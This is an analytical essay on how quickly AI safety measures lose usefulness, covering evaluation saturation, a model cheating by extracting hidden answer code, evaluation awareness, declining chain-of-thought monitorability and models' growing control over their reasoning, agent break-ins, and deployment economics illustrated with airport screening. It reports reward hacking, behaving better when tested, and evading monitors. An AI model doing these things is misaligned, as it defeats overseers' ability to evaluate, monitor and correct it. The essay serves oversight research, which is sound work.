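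The current level is uncertain too. The human times are noisy, and METR (2026) estimated in March that correcting for this could lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out a reduction anywhere from 0 to 60%. In the example with a four-month doubling time, a 30% correction would lower the current level from 4 hours to 2.8 and extend the useful life from three months to five. A 60% correction would extend it to just over eight months. Both figures assume that the ceiling stays fixed.

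An estimate for one kind of work doesn't carry over to another. A January note by METR (2026) reports that horizons on visual computer use, such as clicking through a graphical interface, were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks. If those horizons also doubled every four months, a test of computer use with the same ceiling would last 21 to 27 months longer.

The formula covers only saturation. A test can stop working earlier for other reasons. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems, in February 2026 partly because models had seen some of the problems in training. A test can also stay useful after saturation if the decision depends on a lower level. A developer that must add safeguards once models reach 8 hours can still use METR's suite to establish that a model has passed that point, but not to show that a model is below 40 hours.

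OpenAI's biology tests are in a similar position. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, reports that Astra exceeded the company's warning thresholds on three of four tests of laboratory skills. OpenAI thinks two of those tests may be saturated and is considering retiring them, but it still applies its stricter "High" safeguards to Astra. Saturated tests are good enough for that decision, because their errors lead to extra caution, but they couldn't show that the safeguards were unnecessary.

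### How cheating changed the result for GPT-5.6 Sol

The formula doesn't account for cheating, which METR encountered when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models behind the July break-in. METR (2026) found that Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR normally counts a cheated task as a failure, but it also calculated the result in two other ways.

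| How METR treated cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Time to the 16-hour ceiling, if ability doubles every 4 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 2 months left |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Passed almost 9 months ago |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Passed more than 16 months ago |

The last column applies the formula, assuming no set-up time. The scoring rule changes the answer by more than 18 months, far more than any plausible disagreement about the doubling time would. There is a case for each rule. Counting a cheated attempt as a failure is reasonable because the model has not shown that it can do the task, though it may have been able to do it honestly. Leaving out the cheated attempts, however, removed all the data on several of the long tasks that mattered most.

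METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models in software and research work, but based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. So the suite had stopped supporting the conclusion by itself, even though the standard scoring put Sol below the ceiling. (OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication. METR says that it did not change its conclusions as a result.)

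This is a reason for developers to record the cheating rate next to the score. If the rate rises from one model to the next, the test is becoming less reliable, which may not be visible from the score alone. Making the task environments stricter can fix part of the problem, but this takes time and the next model may find other gaps.

### Behavioural tests and evaluation awareness

Behavioural tests have no upper limit measured in hours. Developers use them to find out whether a model deceives people, cheats or exceeds its authority when it gets the chance. The tests depend mainly on the model behaving as it would elsewhere. Evaluation awareness can break this condition, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. This failure is harder to notice than saturation, which shows up as scores bunched near the top, because the good results could also come from a well-behaved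 model.

Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the measured rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental OpenAI training run. A simple model helps to show how much this matters. Let $m$ be the true rate of misbehaviour and $a$ the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test. If it behaves perfectly in those runs and normally in the others, the testers observe

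$$m_{\text{obs}} = m(1-a).$$

Suppose evaluators observe misbehaviour in 1% of runs. With awareness at 2%, the true rate is 1.02%, and with awareness at 20.6% it is 1.26%. Neither correction is alarming, but with awareness at 90% the true rate would be 10%. The rise to 20.6% is worrying mainly if it continues, if 20.6% is an underestimate, or if the tests the model recognises are the ones that offer the most serious temptations.

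The measured rate could well be too low. OpenAI tracks a related behaviour it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it instead of doing the task. In September 2026 the company revised the Astra system card to stress that its measurements cover only metagaming that appears in the chain of thought. A model can presumably recognise a test without writing that down. Behavioural tests and monitoring could therefore fail together, because a less informative chain of thought would lower the measured awareness regardless of any change in the model's actual awareness.

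METR, an outside evaluator, described the resulting limit in its report on Sol. It had observed "substantial situational awareness" and reasoning about the test environment. It had also seen plenty of open misbehaviour, and found this reassuring in one respect, because it suggested that OpenAI could notice and report misbehaviour. METR wrote that it might become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It added that traditional testing before release cannot determine whether they have, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

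That bears directly on Astra, which OpenAI released about ten weeks later. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, the company's monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. OpenAI attributes this to better alignment, and it did change the training to achieve that. But the lower rate is also consistent with METR's worry. In the system card, OpenAI now warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability and should be considered together with the findings on evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring.

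We can't estimate from this evidence how many months a behavioural test will stay useful. The rise to 20.6% happened over a training run, so we can't calculate a doubling time from it, and nobody has established how much awareness makes a test worthless. It is safer to measure a test's useful life in models. A test can be used on the model for which someone last checked awareness, but the next model needs a new check first. The test's budget should include the cost of that check.

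### Why reading the chain of thought works

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why a monitor can learn something from a model's written reasoning. It is a joint position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and other organisations.

One reason is that models need to write out long reasoning. Nearly all leading models use the transformer architecture, which produces text one small piece at a time. To choose each piece, it passes information through a fixed stack of layers in one direction. Results from later layers can't go back to earlier ones, except through the text the model has written and reads again. A long enough chain of steps, each depending on the one before, therefore has to pass through the text at some point, much as most people need paper for long division. Planning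 a serious attack probably takes many such steps.

The other reason is that models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. This helps in practice, but it is only a tendency, and Korbak and colleagues consider it less robust.

Even if a model needs to write out its reasoning, people may not be able to understand what it writes. They can at present because models learn from enormous amounts of human text and by default use words as people do. A model may also write only part of its reasoning and do the rest internally, leaving out something relevant. The table lists these conditions and what could erode them.

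| Condition | What could erode it | What to measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hard tasks require written reasoning | More capable models; architectures that compute more before writing each word | The hardest problems a model solves without a chain of thought |
| People and monitors can read it | Much more reinforcement learning, which rewards results whether or not the reasoning is clear | How well a reader can follow it |
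| It contains the relevant facts | Training that rewards or penalises the reasoning, directly or indirectly | How well a monitor predicts the model's behaviour from it |
| The model does not shape it for an audience | Growing control over its own reasoning | Controllability: how often it follows instructions about its reasoning |

Several of these are development choices. A developer might reward shorter or more polite reasoning because it looks better or uses less computing. OpenAI avoids this, as its handling of flagged training samples showed, but training that improves the final answers may also change the reasoning indirectly, because the same parts of the model produce both. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), from an industry body, recommends that developers avoid training the reasoning to "look nice", other things being equal. It also recommends architectures that need written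 reasoning, until researchers can learn as much by examining a model's internal activity.

In September 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, a design in which information can go through the same layers more than once before the model writes anything. Several safety experts feared that other companies would copy the design and take it further, until models reasoned in a completely opaque way. Their alarm did not depend on the design making Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, urged the chief scientist of Astra's developer to lead work on an industry standard. One developer's restraint may therefore not be enough to keep monitoring effective across the industry.

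### The evidence that monitorability holds

The early results were good. In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used GPT-4o to monitor a stronger model, o3-mini, for cheating on coding tasks. Their paper, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, reports that reading the chain of thought could be far more effective than watching only actions and outputs. A monitor that can watch a stronger model does not become obsolete as soon as a better model arrives.

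OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) went much further, with 13 evaluations of three kinds across 24 test environments. In an intervention test, researchers change the prompt, such as by adding a hint, and see whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that the change influenced the answer. A process test uses problems with only a few valid solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took. In an outcome-property test, the monitor has to predict whether the model did something that the researchers can check independently, such as cheating.

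Guan, Wang and colleagues introduced a score for this purpose in *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind the study. It combines the share of real cases that the monitor catches with the share of harmless cases that it leaves alone. OpenAI's charts show the product of the two, so a monitor that catches 90% of real cases and clears 80% of harmless ones scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0 because it clears no harmless cases.

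OpenAI found most leading reasoning models fairly easy to monitor, and the chain of thought helped a great deal in almost every setting. Models that reasoned for longer were usually easier to monitor. In two large reinforcement learning runs that OpenAI followed, monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little. But these were only two runs, and OpenAI said much larger ones might have a different effect. Results also varied by topic, and monitorability was very low on one test of sycophancy.

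A later study, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, examined the condition in the last row of the table. The researchers took more than 13,000 tasks from established benchmarks and added one instruction to each about the reasoning itself, such as using only lowercase letters. The 13 models complied in 0.1% to 15.4% of cases. Often a model's reasoning included a statement that it was failing to comply, but the failure continued. Compliance also fell as models reasoned for longer, and in one small model it fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning.

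These results are evidence against the claim that more training always makes monitoring worse. However, following an instruction about lowercase letters is only a stand-in for what a badly behaved model might do with its reasoning. OpenAI did not know why control was so low or whether it would stay low, and called the test a "canary", an early warning.

### The evidence that it is declining

The warning came in September 2026, in results from UK AISI's pre-release testing of Astra, which OpenAI included in its system card. Astra followed an instruction about its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. Sol's figure was itself far above the 15.4% in OpenAI's study, but that gap may reflect different instructions or tasks, so only the comparison between Astra and Sol is reliable. As with earlier models, Astra's control over its reasoning fell considerably over longer stretches.

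AISI also measured a time horizon for competition mathematics without any chain of thought. It was 3.6 minutes for Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra, an increase of 3.1 doublings. Suppose a developer had decided that it could no longer rely on written reasoning once this horizon reached an hour. With a doubling time of four months, it would have expected 16 months of use based on Sol's result, but less than four based on Astra's. The one-hour limit is invented, and nobody knows what the right limit would be for hacking or sabotage, but the example shows how one release can shorten the estimate by a year.

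The mathematics result may be inflated, because AISI could not rule out that Astra had seen some of the problems in training. AISI also had little time and could not finish testing Astra as an agent. It concluded that Astra had capabilities that could let it evade monitoring, but it had not tested whether Astra succeeds in doing so and made no claim about the model's overall monitorability. It found Astra's reasoning compressed and sometimes unclear but generally understandable.

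OpenAI was more definite in its *Safety overview* (2026), which states that Astra is less monitorable than Sol, has more control over its reasoning and is less likely to put incriminating information there. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the phrase "substantial decrease" from the system card. The drop also affected monitors that see the model's full record, including its actions, which suggests that seeing the actions doesn't fully make up for less informative reasoning.

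Other evidence is more encouraging. OpenAI says that its findings about evasion come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade, and Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. The company found no evidence that Astra hides complex reasoning inside ordinary text, so the risk may be mostly confined to tasks that need little reasoning. If so, monitoring still works best on long and difficult plans, as Korbak and colleagues expected.

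Three days after Astra's release, OpenAI's chief scientist wrote in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that the company's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring was "progressively diminishing". He called the technique OpenAI's primary bet for checking its alignment methods. He gave three causes for the decline. First, models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and tools, and developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning unsupervised. Second, models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Third, better initial training makes them more capable without written reasoning. He thought these problems might be solvable, partly by combining the chain of thought with monitors that read a model's internal activity.

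His explanation helps reconcile the December 2025 results with the decline. OpenAI had found little harm from reinforcement learning at the scale used then, and that may still be true. But in the same study it warned that larger models might do more of their thinking internally, and Pachocki now lists something similar as a cause. A developer relying only on the reassuring measurement would have missed that risk.

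OpenAI had announced the expansion of its monitoring less than three weeks before Pachocki's essay. The decision may still have been right, because existing monitors took little time to set up and a few months of good protection after a break-in are valuable. But on this evidence the company should plan for the monitoring to stay useful for a few model releases, unless the research he describes succeeds.

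### How far to trust the measurements

Estimating how long a technique will keep working requires a trend across models, and monitorability scores are not ideal for this. In intervention tests with hints, researchers must discard questions on which the hint does not reliably change the answer. A hint may change one model's answer but not another's, so the two models are scored on different sets of questions, which may explain part of the difference in their scores. Process tests count only correct answers, and they measure how often a monitor recognises the steps the model took but not how often it raises a false alarm.

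Outcome-property tests are closest to the monitor's real job because they include actual misbehaviour, but their cases are hard to label correctly. OpenAI makes some coding tasks "impossible" by setting a length limit far below the length of a reference solution, assuming that only a cheating program could pass. If the reference solution is long-winded, an honest program can sometimes fit the limit, and the monitor then loses marks for not flagging it. OpenAI has pointed out that, as alignment improves, models may also misbehave too rarely in these tests to produce a useful score.

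These problems could exaggerate or hide a decline, which is a reason to use several measurements that fail in different ways. For Astra, the monitorability scores, the controllability test and the mathematics test without written reasoning all moved in the same direction, and two of those results came from an outside body. The decline is therefore fairly credible, though its size is much less certain.

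### Extending the useful life

A developer can also slow the erosion. OpenAI found that a smaller model reasoning for longer could nearly match a larger one reasoning briefly, and was easier to monitor. This choice requires extra computing or slightly lowers ability, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". Asking a model follow-up questions and reading its reasoning about them also helped, although OpenAI had tried only a few kinds of question. Korbak and colleagues suggest that a developer could go back to an earlier version of the model if monitorability drops during training.

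Each of these measures requires a developer to give something up to keep a technique working, and it's possible to give up too much. Korbak and colleagues thought it plausible, though far from clear, that some training applied directly to the reasoning could make models considerably better aligned. A developer that had promised never to train the chain of thought directly would have to give up that benefit, even if the training would improve safety more than it would weaken monitoring.

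## Deciding how much to deploy at once

An estimate of useful life helps a developer decide how many of its systems to put a technique on. A bulk commitment protects all of them immediately, but if the models outgrow the technique, the developer has to replace it everywhere. A staged commitment would leave fewer systems to change in that case, but it leaves the less dangerous uses unprotected until the review. The developer has to compare the likely saving from waiting with the harm that the unprotected uses could do in the meantime.

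### What it is worth to decide later

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, explained the value of waiting with the example of wilderness that its owner can develop now or later. Development is permanent, and nobody knows how much people will value the wilderness in future, but the owner will know more later. Preserving the land this year lets the owner decide next year with better information. Preservation therefore has an extra value, called quasi-option value, even for an owner who doesn't mind risk.

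Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result using the example of a planned ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages make irreversible decisions too often.

Spending can be irreversible too. The OECD, an economic organisation of mostly wealthy countries, gives the example of equipment with only one use, such as a fishing fleet. A developer likewise can't recover the months its engineers spend tuning a monitor.

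The following example is invented, and its units could be millions of dollars or weeks of engineering time. A developer can deploy technique A on all its systems for 100. If A fails within six months, replacing it everywhere costs another 140. Alternatively, the developer can spend 60 to put A on the most dangerous uses and review it after six months. If A still works, extending it to everything else costs 60. If A has failed, moving everything to another technique costs 120. The developer thinks that A has a 60% chance of still working. The expected costs are:

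$$\text{Full deployment: } 100 + 0.4 \times 140 = 156$$

$$\text{Staged deployment: } 60 + 0.6 \times 60 + 0.4 \times 120 = 144$$

Staging saves 12 on average, so it is better only if the expected harm that A would have prevented in the uncovered uses over the six months is below 12. If a serious incident would cause 600 in harm and A would stop 70% of such incidents, that expected harm reaches 12 when the chance of an incident is about 2.9%.

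The saving depends on being able to act on the review. If the developer decided today to extend A after six months whatever the review found, staged deployment would cost 60 + 60 + 0.4 × 140 = 176, which is 20 more than full deployment. Acting on the review lowers the cost to 144, so the option value is 32. Henry's planner, who ignores the chance to learn, would compare 156 for full deployment with 176 for staged deployment and deploy A everywhere.

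*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives the general rule, which is to make an irreversible investment only when the loss from deferring it exceeds the value of the information gained by waiting. In the example, the loss from deferring is 20 plus the harm from the uncovered uses, and the information is worth 32.

The result is sensitive to the estimate of A's useful life:

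| Chance that A still works after six months | Expected cost of full deployment | Expected cost of staged deployment | Staging is better if the expected harm is below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 184 | 156 | 28 |
| 60% | 156 | 144 | 12 |
| 75% | 135 | 135 | 0 |
| 90% | 114 | 126 | Never |

Above 75%, full deployment is cheaper even without counting the harm. A developer whose technique relies on the chain of thought should be careful about assuming such a high figure, since Pachocki expects monitorability to keep declining, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026).

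The example also assumes that the review is always correct. If it misses some failures, the developer will sometimes extend a technique that no longer works. If the review detects a share $r$ of failures and never raises a false alarm, staged deployment costs $176 - 32r$, which is less than 156 only if $r$ is above 62.5%. That is hard to achieve for techniques that can fail without any visible sign, such as behavioural tests that a model has learned to recognise. A developer that has no good way to detect failure should not pay extra for a review.

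### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge described a wider version of the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology early in its life, but they don't yet know enough about its harmful effects to change it well. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that many of those effects appear only after people have deployed the technology widely and built it into economic and social life. By then, changing it is expensive because other things depend on it.

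Collingridge's dilemma is about technologies that need controlling, but it also applies to the techniques for controlling them. During an alarm, a developer knows least about a new monitor at the time when choosing a different one is easiest.

Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, which he called corrigible. (In AI safety, the word usually describes a system that lets people correct it.) A decision is corrigible if people can discover and undo a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does little damage. He also recommended keeping a range of alternatives open. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, review his work critically and relate it to later ideas about responsible innovation and to incrementalism, which means proceeding in small steps.

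A developer can make a decision easy to correct by deploying in small steps, or by deploying widely and making removal easy. In the example, suppose installing the replacement everywhere makes up 100 of the cost of changing over. Removing A then costs 40 after full deployment (140 − 100) and 20 after staged deployment (120 − 100). If removal cost nothing, the expected costs would fall to 140 for full deployment and 136 for staged deployment, and staging would be better only if the expected harm were below 4. Making removal easier therefore strengthens the case for acting fast.

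Collingridge's advice is harder to apply when both mistakes are serious. A developer that covers too much can waste a lot of money, while one that covers too little may let an agent escape and damage someone else's systems. His test favours whichever mistake the developer would notice sooner and could repair more cheaply. During an alarm, that mistake is often covering too much.

### Airport screening after September 2001

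The United States created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Over the next decade, the agency made three large, hurried commitments to screening equipment. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied all three, so there is good evidence about their costs and how the equipment was tested.

The TSA's first commitment was to checked baggage. The law required it to have enough equipment to screen every checked bag for explosives by 31 December 2002. Stefani (2002) testified that the TSA also had to staff the passenger checkpoints by 19 November, and that it expected to need up to 33,000 people to do so. In June 2002 the TSA hired Boeing to install the baggage equipment and train 21,500 screeners (Government Executive, *TSA awards baggage screening contract to Boeing*, 2002).

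There were two kinds of machine. Large scanners looked inside bags using X-ray tomography, as hospital CT scanners do. Smaller, cheaper trace machines detected chemical residues of explosives. *Rethinking Checked-Baggage*, a report by the free-market think tank Reason Foundation, argued that manufacturers could not build enough large scanners in time. It put the scanners' false alarm rate at nearly 30% and their speed at 150 to 200 bags an hour. At those rates, one scanner would send roughly 45 to 60 harmless bags an hour for further checks.

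In November 2002 Congress allowed extensions for airports that could not install the machines by the deadline. Those airports still had to screen every bag, but could use manual searches and dogs (Government Executive, *Security agency expects airports to meet baggage screening deadline*, 2002). The TSA then claimed to have met the deadline, though the aviation news site FlightGlobal reported that several airports were using rudimentary methods. The TSA also missed the extended deadline of the end of 2003, according to GAO's July 2005 testimony *Aviation Security*.

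Even so, the TSA got a lot done quickly. Boeing's contract put more than 7,000 pieces of detection equipment in about 450 airports, according to AJOT's *TSA extends Boeing contract for aviation security equipment*. If the agency had waited for a better arrangement, many bags would have gone without this screening for years.

The haste also wasted money. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the TSA's parent department, called Boeing's profit disproportionately high for its costs and risk. SecurityInfoWatch's *TSA Accused of Overpaying Boeing for Airport Security Contract* reported that the TSA cited Congress's deadlines in its defence. The excess was about $49 million on a $1.2 billion contract, according to a Wall Street Journal article reproduced in Shostack + Friends Blog's *TSA Wastes More of Your Money* (2004). That is about 4% of the contract, which might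 be a fair price for speed. The TSA committed more to maintenance, almost $470 million for fiscal years 2002 to 2005, according to GAO.

The most expensive mistake was probably keeping the emergency arrangement for too long. Trace machines needed many staff. The alternative was to build large scanners into the conveyor belts that carry bags to the aircraft, known as an in-line system. In July 2005, GAO reported a TSA estimate that in-line systems at nine airports would recover the initial investment in a little over a year and save about $1.3 billion over seven years. But the TSA made this calculation only after it had agreed to help fund the systems. GAO found that the agency had not systematically analyzed where else they would save money. The TSA published a ranking of airports only in February 2006, more than three years after the original deadline. The main criticism is therefore that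 it did not plan to replace the trace machines at the time it was buying them, rather than that it bought them quickly.

### Two attempts to screen passengers for explosives

The second commitment was to explosives trace portals, or "puffers". These machines blow air at a passenger and analyse the particles that come loose. According to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2009), the TSA bought 207 and put 101 into 36 airports. Tests in 2004 and 2005 had suggested that earlier models were unreliable, and the TSA didn't test the final models in working airports. It also checked them against only some of the 157 requirements it had set.

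Even the field tests the TSA did run were misleading, because the manufacturers had supplied machines configured differently from those in the laboratory tests. The manufacturers then needed more than six months to recreate the laboratory versions. During that time, the TSA decided to buy portals from General Electric without competition. Officials told GAO that they had wanted to respond quickly to the threat of suicide bombers and had intended to fix the problems after deployment, but they could not explain how they would have fixed them.

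Dirt and humidity in the airports affected the machines. From January to May 2006, General Electric's portals averaged 559 hours between critical failures, against a requirement of 1,460. Availability was 98.05%, much closer to the required 98.38%. The TSA stopped further deployment that June and could not say whether the portals worked better than the procedures it already had.

A fairly small trial could have revealed the problem. Ten portals running 16 hours a day for 90 days would total 14,400 hours of operation. Machines that met the requirement would have about 10 critical failures in that time, while machines as unreliable as those in service would have about 26. The TSA tried portals at several airports for several months beforehand, but one official said the tests had produced too little data.

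The TSA limited its loss by stopping early. It had expected to install 434 portals, according to AviationPros' *"Puffer" Bomb Screeners a Bust*, but fewer than a quarter went into service. Blogger Paul (2009), writing on the TSA's blog, put total spending at about $29.6 million, including $6.2 million for maintenance. He also reported that the agency had opened a facility to test equipment in simulated airport conditions before deploying it.

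The third commitment followed a new alarm on 25 December 2009, when a passenger tried to blow up Northwest flight 253 with explosives hidden in his underwear. According to *Aviation Security*, testimony by a GAO director (Lord, 2010), the TSA responded by raising its planned number of body scanners from 878 to 1,800 and deciding to use them for ordinary screening where feasible, instead of only for extra checks on selected passengers.

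This decision had better support than the purchase of the portals. The TSA said that it had completed operational tests late in 2009, before full deployment began, and that the scanners did as well as a physical search. They were also faster, taking about 20 seconds per passenger instead of two minutes. But GAO was still verifying the tests, and it was unclear whether a scanner would have detected the December bomb. (The attacker had boarded in Amsterdam, so scanners at American checkpoints would not have screened him anyway.)

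The TSA had not done a cost-benefit analysis of either the original plan or the larger one. It said its estimate of lifetime costs and its comparison of alternatives gave equivalent information. Each scanner cost about $170,000 and needed three full-time staff, who GAO estimated would together cost $369,764 a year. Over a scanner's expected seven-year life, staffing would cost about $2.6 million, or 15 times the purchase price. GAO estimated that staffing the extra 922 machines could cost up to $2.4 billion.

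The TSA planned to buy two types of scanner. One used millimetre-wave radio energy, and the other, called backscatter, used low-level X-rays. To protect passengers' privacy, Congress required software that replaces the image of the passenger's body with a generic outline. In 2013 the agency removed the backscatter machines because their manufacturer could not supply this software in time. The removal shows that a technique can become unusable because the requirements change, though it is little evidence of how well the machines detected explosives.

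The TSA could have partly anticipated this requirement. Lord noted in March 2010 that people had raised privacy concerns and that the agency was evaluating a "stick figure" display. The TSA had by then bought 150 backscatter machines and was only beginning to install them. It could have delayed further orders of them until the manufacturer had working software.

### How well the comparison with airports holds

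Monitoring software should be cheaper to replace than airport equipment. It needs no floor space, and a developer can delete an unsuccessful monitor, whereas the TSA had 116 portals in storage in April 2009. A developer can also run a new monitor alongside the existing one or on old records, as OpenAI did when it replayed the July incident. Reviewing a monitor therefore takes less time than reviewing an airport scanner, which can't be tested on past passengers.

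But most of the cost of the scanners was for staff, so the purchase price can be a poor guide to the total commitment. A monitor also needs people to answer alerts, rules for which alerts to handle first, and labelled examples for training and tuning it. Some of this will carry over to another monitor. Responders who know how to stop a training run can still do so, but they may have to learn what the new alerts mean. Examples labelled "suspicious reasoning" will be of little use to a detector that analyzes only network traffic.

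OpenAI's move to stronger isolation in August 2026 shows that changing safety software can be expensive too. OpenAI reported substantial engineering work, great cost and delays to its frontier research, and a significant number of Astra jobs were still on hold, waiting to be moved. This suggests that replacing a safety technique across a developer's research is harder than updating an app, but we can't infer the cost of a new monitor from a change to isolation.

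Promises are hard to change in both fields. Congress had to pass another law to give airports more time. A developer can revise its policy more easily, but if it has announced that it uses a particular monitor on every training run, withdrawing that monitor will look like a reduction in safety even when the replacement is better.

The largest difference between explosives detection and AI safety may be how fast the threat changes. A machine that detects a given explosive remains useful for as long as attackers use that explosive, whereas a new AI model may make a monitor ineffective within months. In AI, cheap replacement favours deploying widely at once, but the shorter useful life favours deploying in stages. Choosing between them requires numbers for the technique concerned.

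### The case for covering everything

Arrow and Fisher's argument can also support bulk commitment. In their example, development was irreversible and waiting kept the options open. In an AI alarm, harm to outsiders may be the irreversible part. A developer can switch off an unnecessary monitor and end its computing overhead, which OpenAI put at roughly 20%, but it can't recall private data that an agent has copied and published. On this view, monitoring everything keeps more options open.

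In the invented example, full deployment was justified once the probability of an incident costing 600 exceeded about 2.9%. If the incident would cost 6,000, the threshold falls to about 0.29%. A developer can rarely show that the probability is that low, especially in the weeks after an incident. This is the best reason for bulk commitment, and it is a strong one wherever an unmonitored agent could do serious and permanent damage.

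Irreversibility is also not always a reason to wait, even in economists' models. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for preserving flexibility holds more widely than people generally recognise, but can fail when later benefits are a poor substitute for benefits now. Safety techniques may often fit that exception, because good protection next year does not help the victim of a break-in this month.

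Deploying a monitor more widely can also help a developer learn about it sooner. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. But an AI developer learns about a monitor mainly by using it. If it doesn't deploy the monitor anywhere, it may know little more after six months. And if serious misbehaviour is rare, a monitor that covers twice as much comparable activity will encounter a given number of cases in about half the time.

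OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to develop new tests and safeguards. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the model's misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the actions they missed to be of low severity. That judgement is open to question, because in one of those cases the model tried, without a good reason, to get into computing environments belonging to other employees.

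However, this was *limited* use, so it also supports a staged commitment. A developer can learn most of what it needs to know from a first stage that includes enough activity of the right kinds. It won't necessarily learn more from wider use, because someone has to measure the results. GAO found that the TSA did not ensure that its screening equipment still met detection requirements after deployment. When DHS tested samples of two types of equipment in 2015 and 2016, some machines no longer met them.

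With partial coverage, the developer may also leave the wrong things uncovered, as OpenAI did before the July incident. In aviation, an attacker can look for the airport with the weakest screening, and a bag from that airport may transfer to another flight. An AI agent doesn't usually choose where it runs, but an agent searching for a way out may find one through an unmonitored system.

The July incident is good evidence against relying on OpenAI's earlier ranking of its risks, but weaker evidence against ranking them at all. A ranking based on what the agents could do and which restrictions OpenAI had removed might have put the July evaluation near the top. But people ranking risks in an alarm have little time and may make similar mistakes, so they should cover more of the risks the less they trust their ranking.

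A second stage may also never happen. Once the alarm has passed, managers may spend the second stage's budget on something else, leaving the uncovered uses uncovered. In the example, the developer should count that harm too, unless it has already set aside the money and fixed a date for the review.

### Protecting the uses that have to wait

A developer can apply a simple method to all its models while it introduces the new technique in stages. American airports did this in 2002, when those still waiting for screening machines checked bags with dogs and manual searches. The substitutes were slower, but they meant that the urgent task of checking every bag did not depend on the harder decision of which equipment to buy.

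A developer can also pause the uncovered uses, as OpenAI did with some of its research jobs after the July incident. In the invented example, pausing reduces the harm from uncovered uses to zero, so staging is better if the loss from delayed work is less than 12. The loss may be far greater for a developer whose main research depends on those jobs, but many uses can probably wait a few weeks.

If neither is practical, the developer can review a random sample of the uncovered uses, as OpenAI does with activity that its activation probes let through. In the example, covering those uses fully would add 40 to the initial cost, so a 5% sample would cost about 2 if costs rise in proportion to activity.

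Suppose a developer divides an agent's activity into stretches and selects each one for review independently with a 5% chance. If the agent misbehaves in 20 stretches, the chance that at least one of them is selected is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). With 60 stretches, it is 95%. The reviewer still has to recognise the misbehaviour, and may see it too late. If the agent needs only one action to do the damage, the chance of selecting the stretch that contains it is 5%. Sampling is therefore a reasonable protection against long operations like the one in July, but uses in which a single action could cause permanent harm need full coverage or a pause.

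## Keeping a second technique ready for use

A planned review is useful only if the developer has another technique to switch to when the review goes badly. The option value calculation assumed that one would be available. During an alarm, though, few people have time to work on a technique that nobody intends to use yet.

A developer can run a second technique alongside the main one as a second layer, or hold it in reserve in case the main one fails. A second layer, as in the stages of OpenAI's monitoring, may catch individual incidents that the main technique misses. A reserve helps when a new model makes the main technique useless. It also costs less, because the developer only has to run it on samples and in trials.

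A technique that works well as a second layer alongside the main technique can be a poor reserve to replace it, since it may depend on the main technique for part of the work. Neither a second layer nor a reserve helps much if it fails under the same conditions as the main technique.

### The arithmetic of shared failure

Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of incidents. If their failures are independent, both miss the same incident 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. Now suppose 30% of each monitor's failures have a common cause, such as a model that leaves its intentions out of its chain of thought. That cause defeats both monitors in 3% of incidents. Their other failures, 7% for each monitor, coincide by chance in about 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.5% of incidents. Together the monitors miss about 3.5% of incidents, compared with 1% if their failures were independent.

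In general, if each technique fails with probability $p$ and a share $\beta$ of its failures comes from the common cause, then

$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx \beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^2.$$

The table applies this to techniques that each fail 10% of the time.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Both fail | Chance that the second fails when the first has failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1% | 10% |
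| 10% | 1.8% | 18% |
| 30% | 3.5% | 35% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 53% |
| 100% | 10% | 100% |

The last column matters most for a reserve, because a developer uses it only after the main technique has failed. If 30% of each technique's failures come from a cause they share, a reserve that fails 10% of the time overall will fail 35% of the times the developer needs it.

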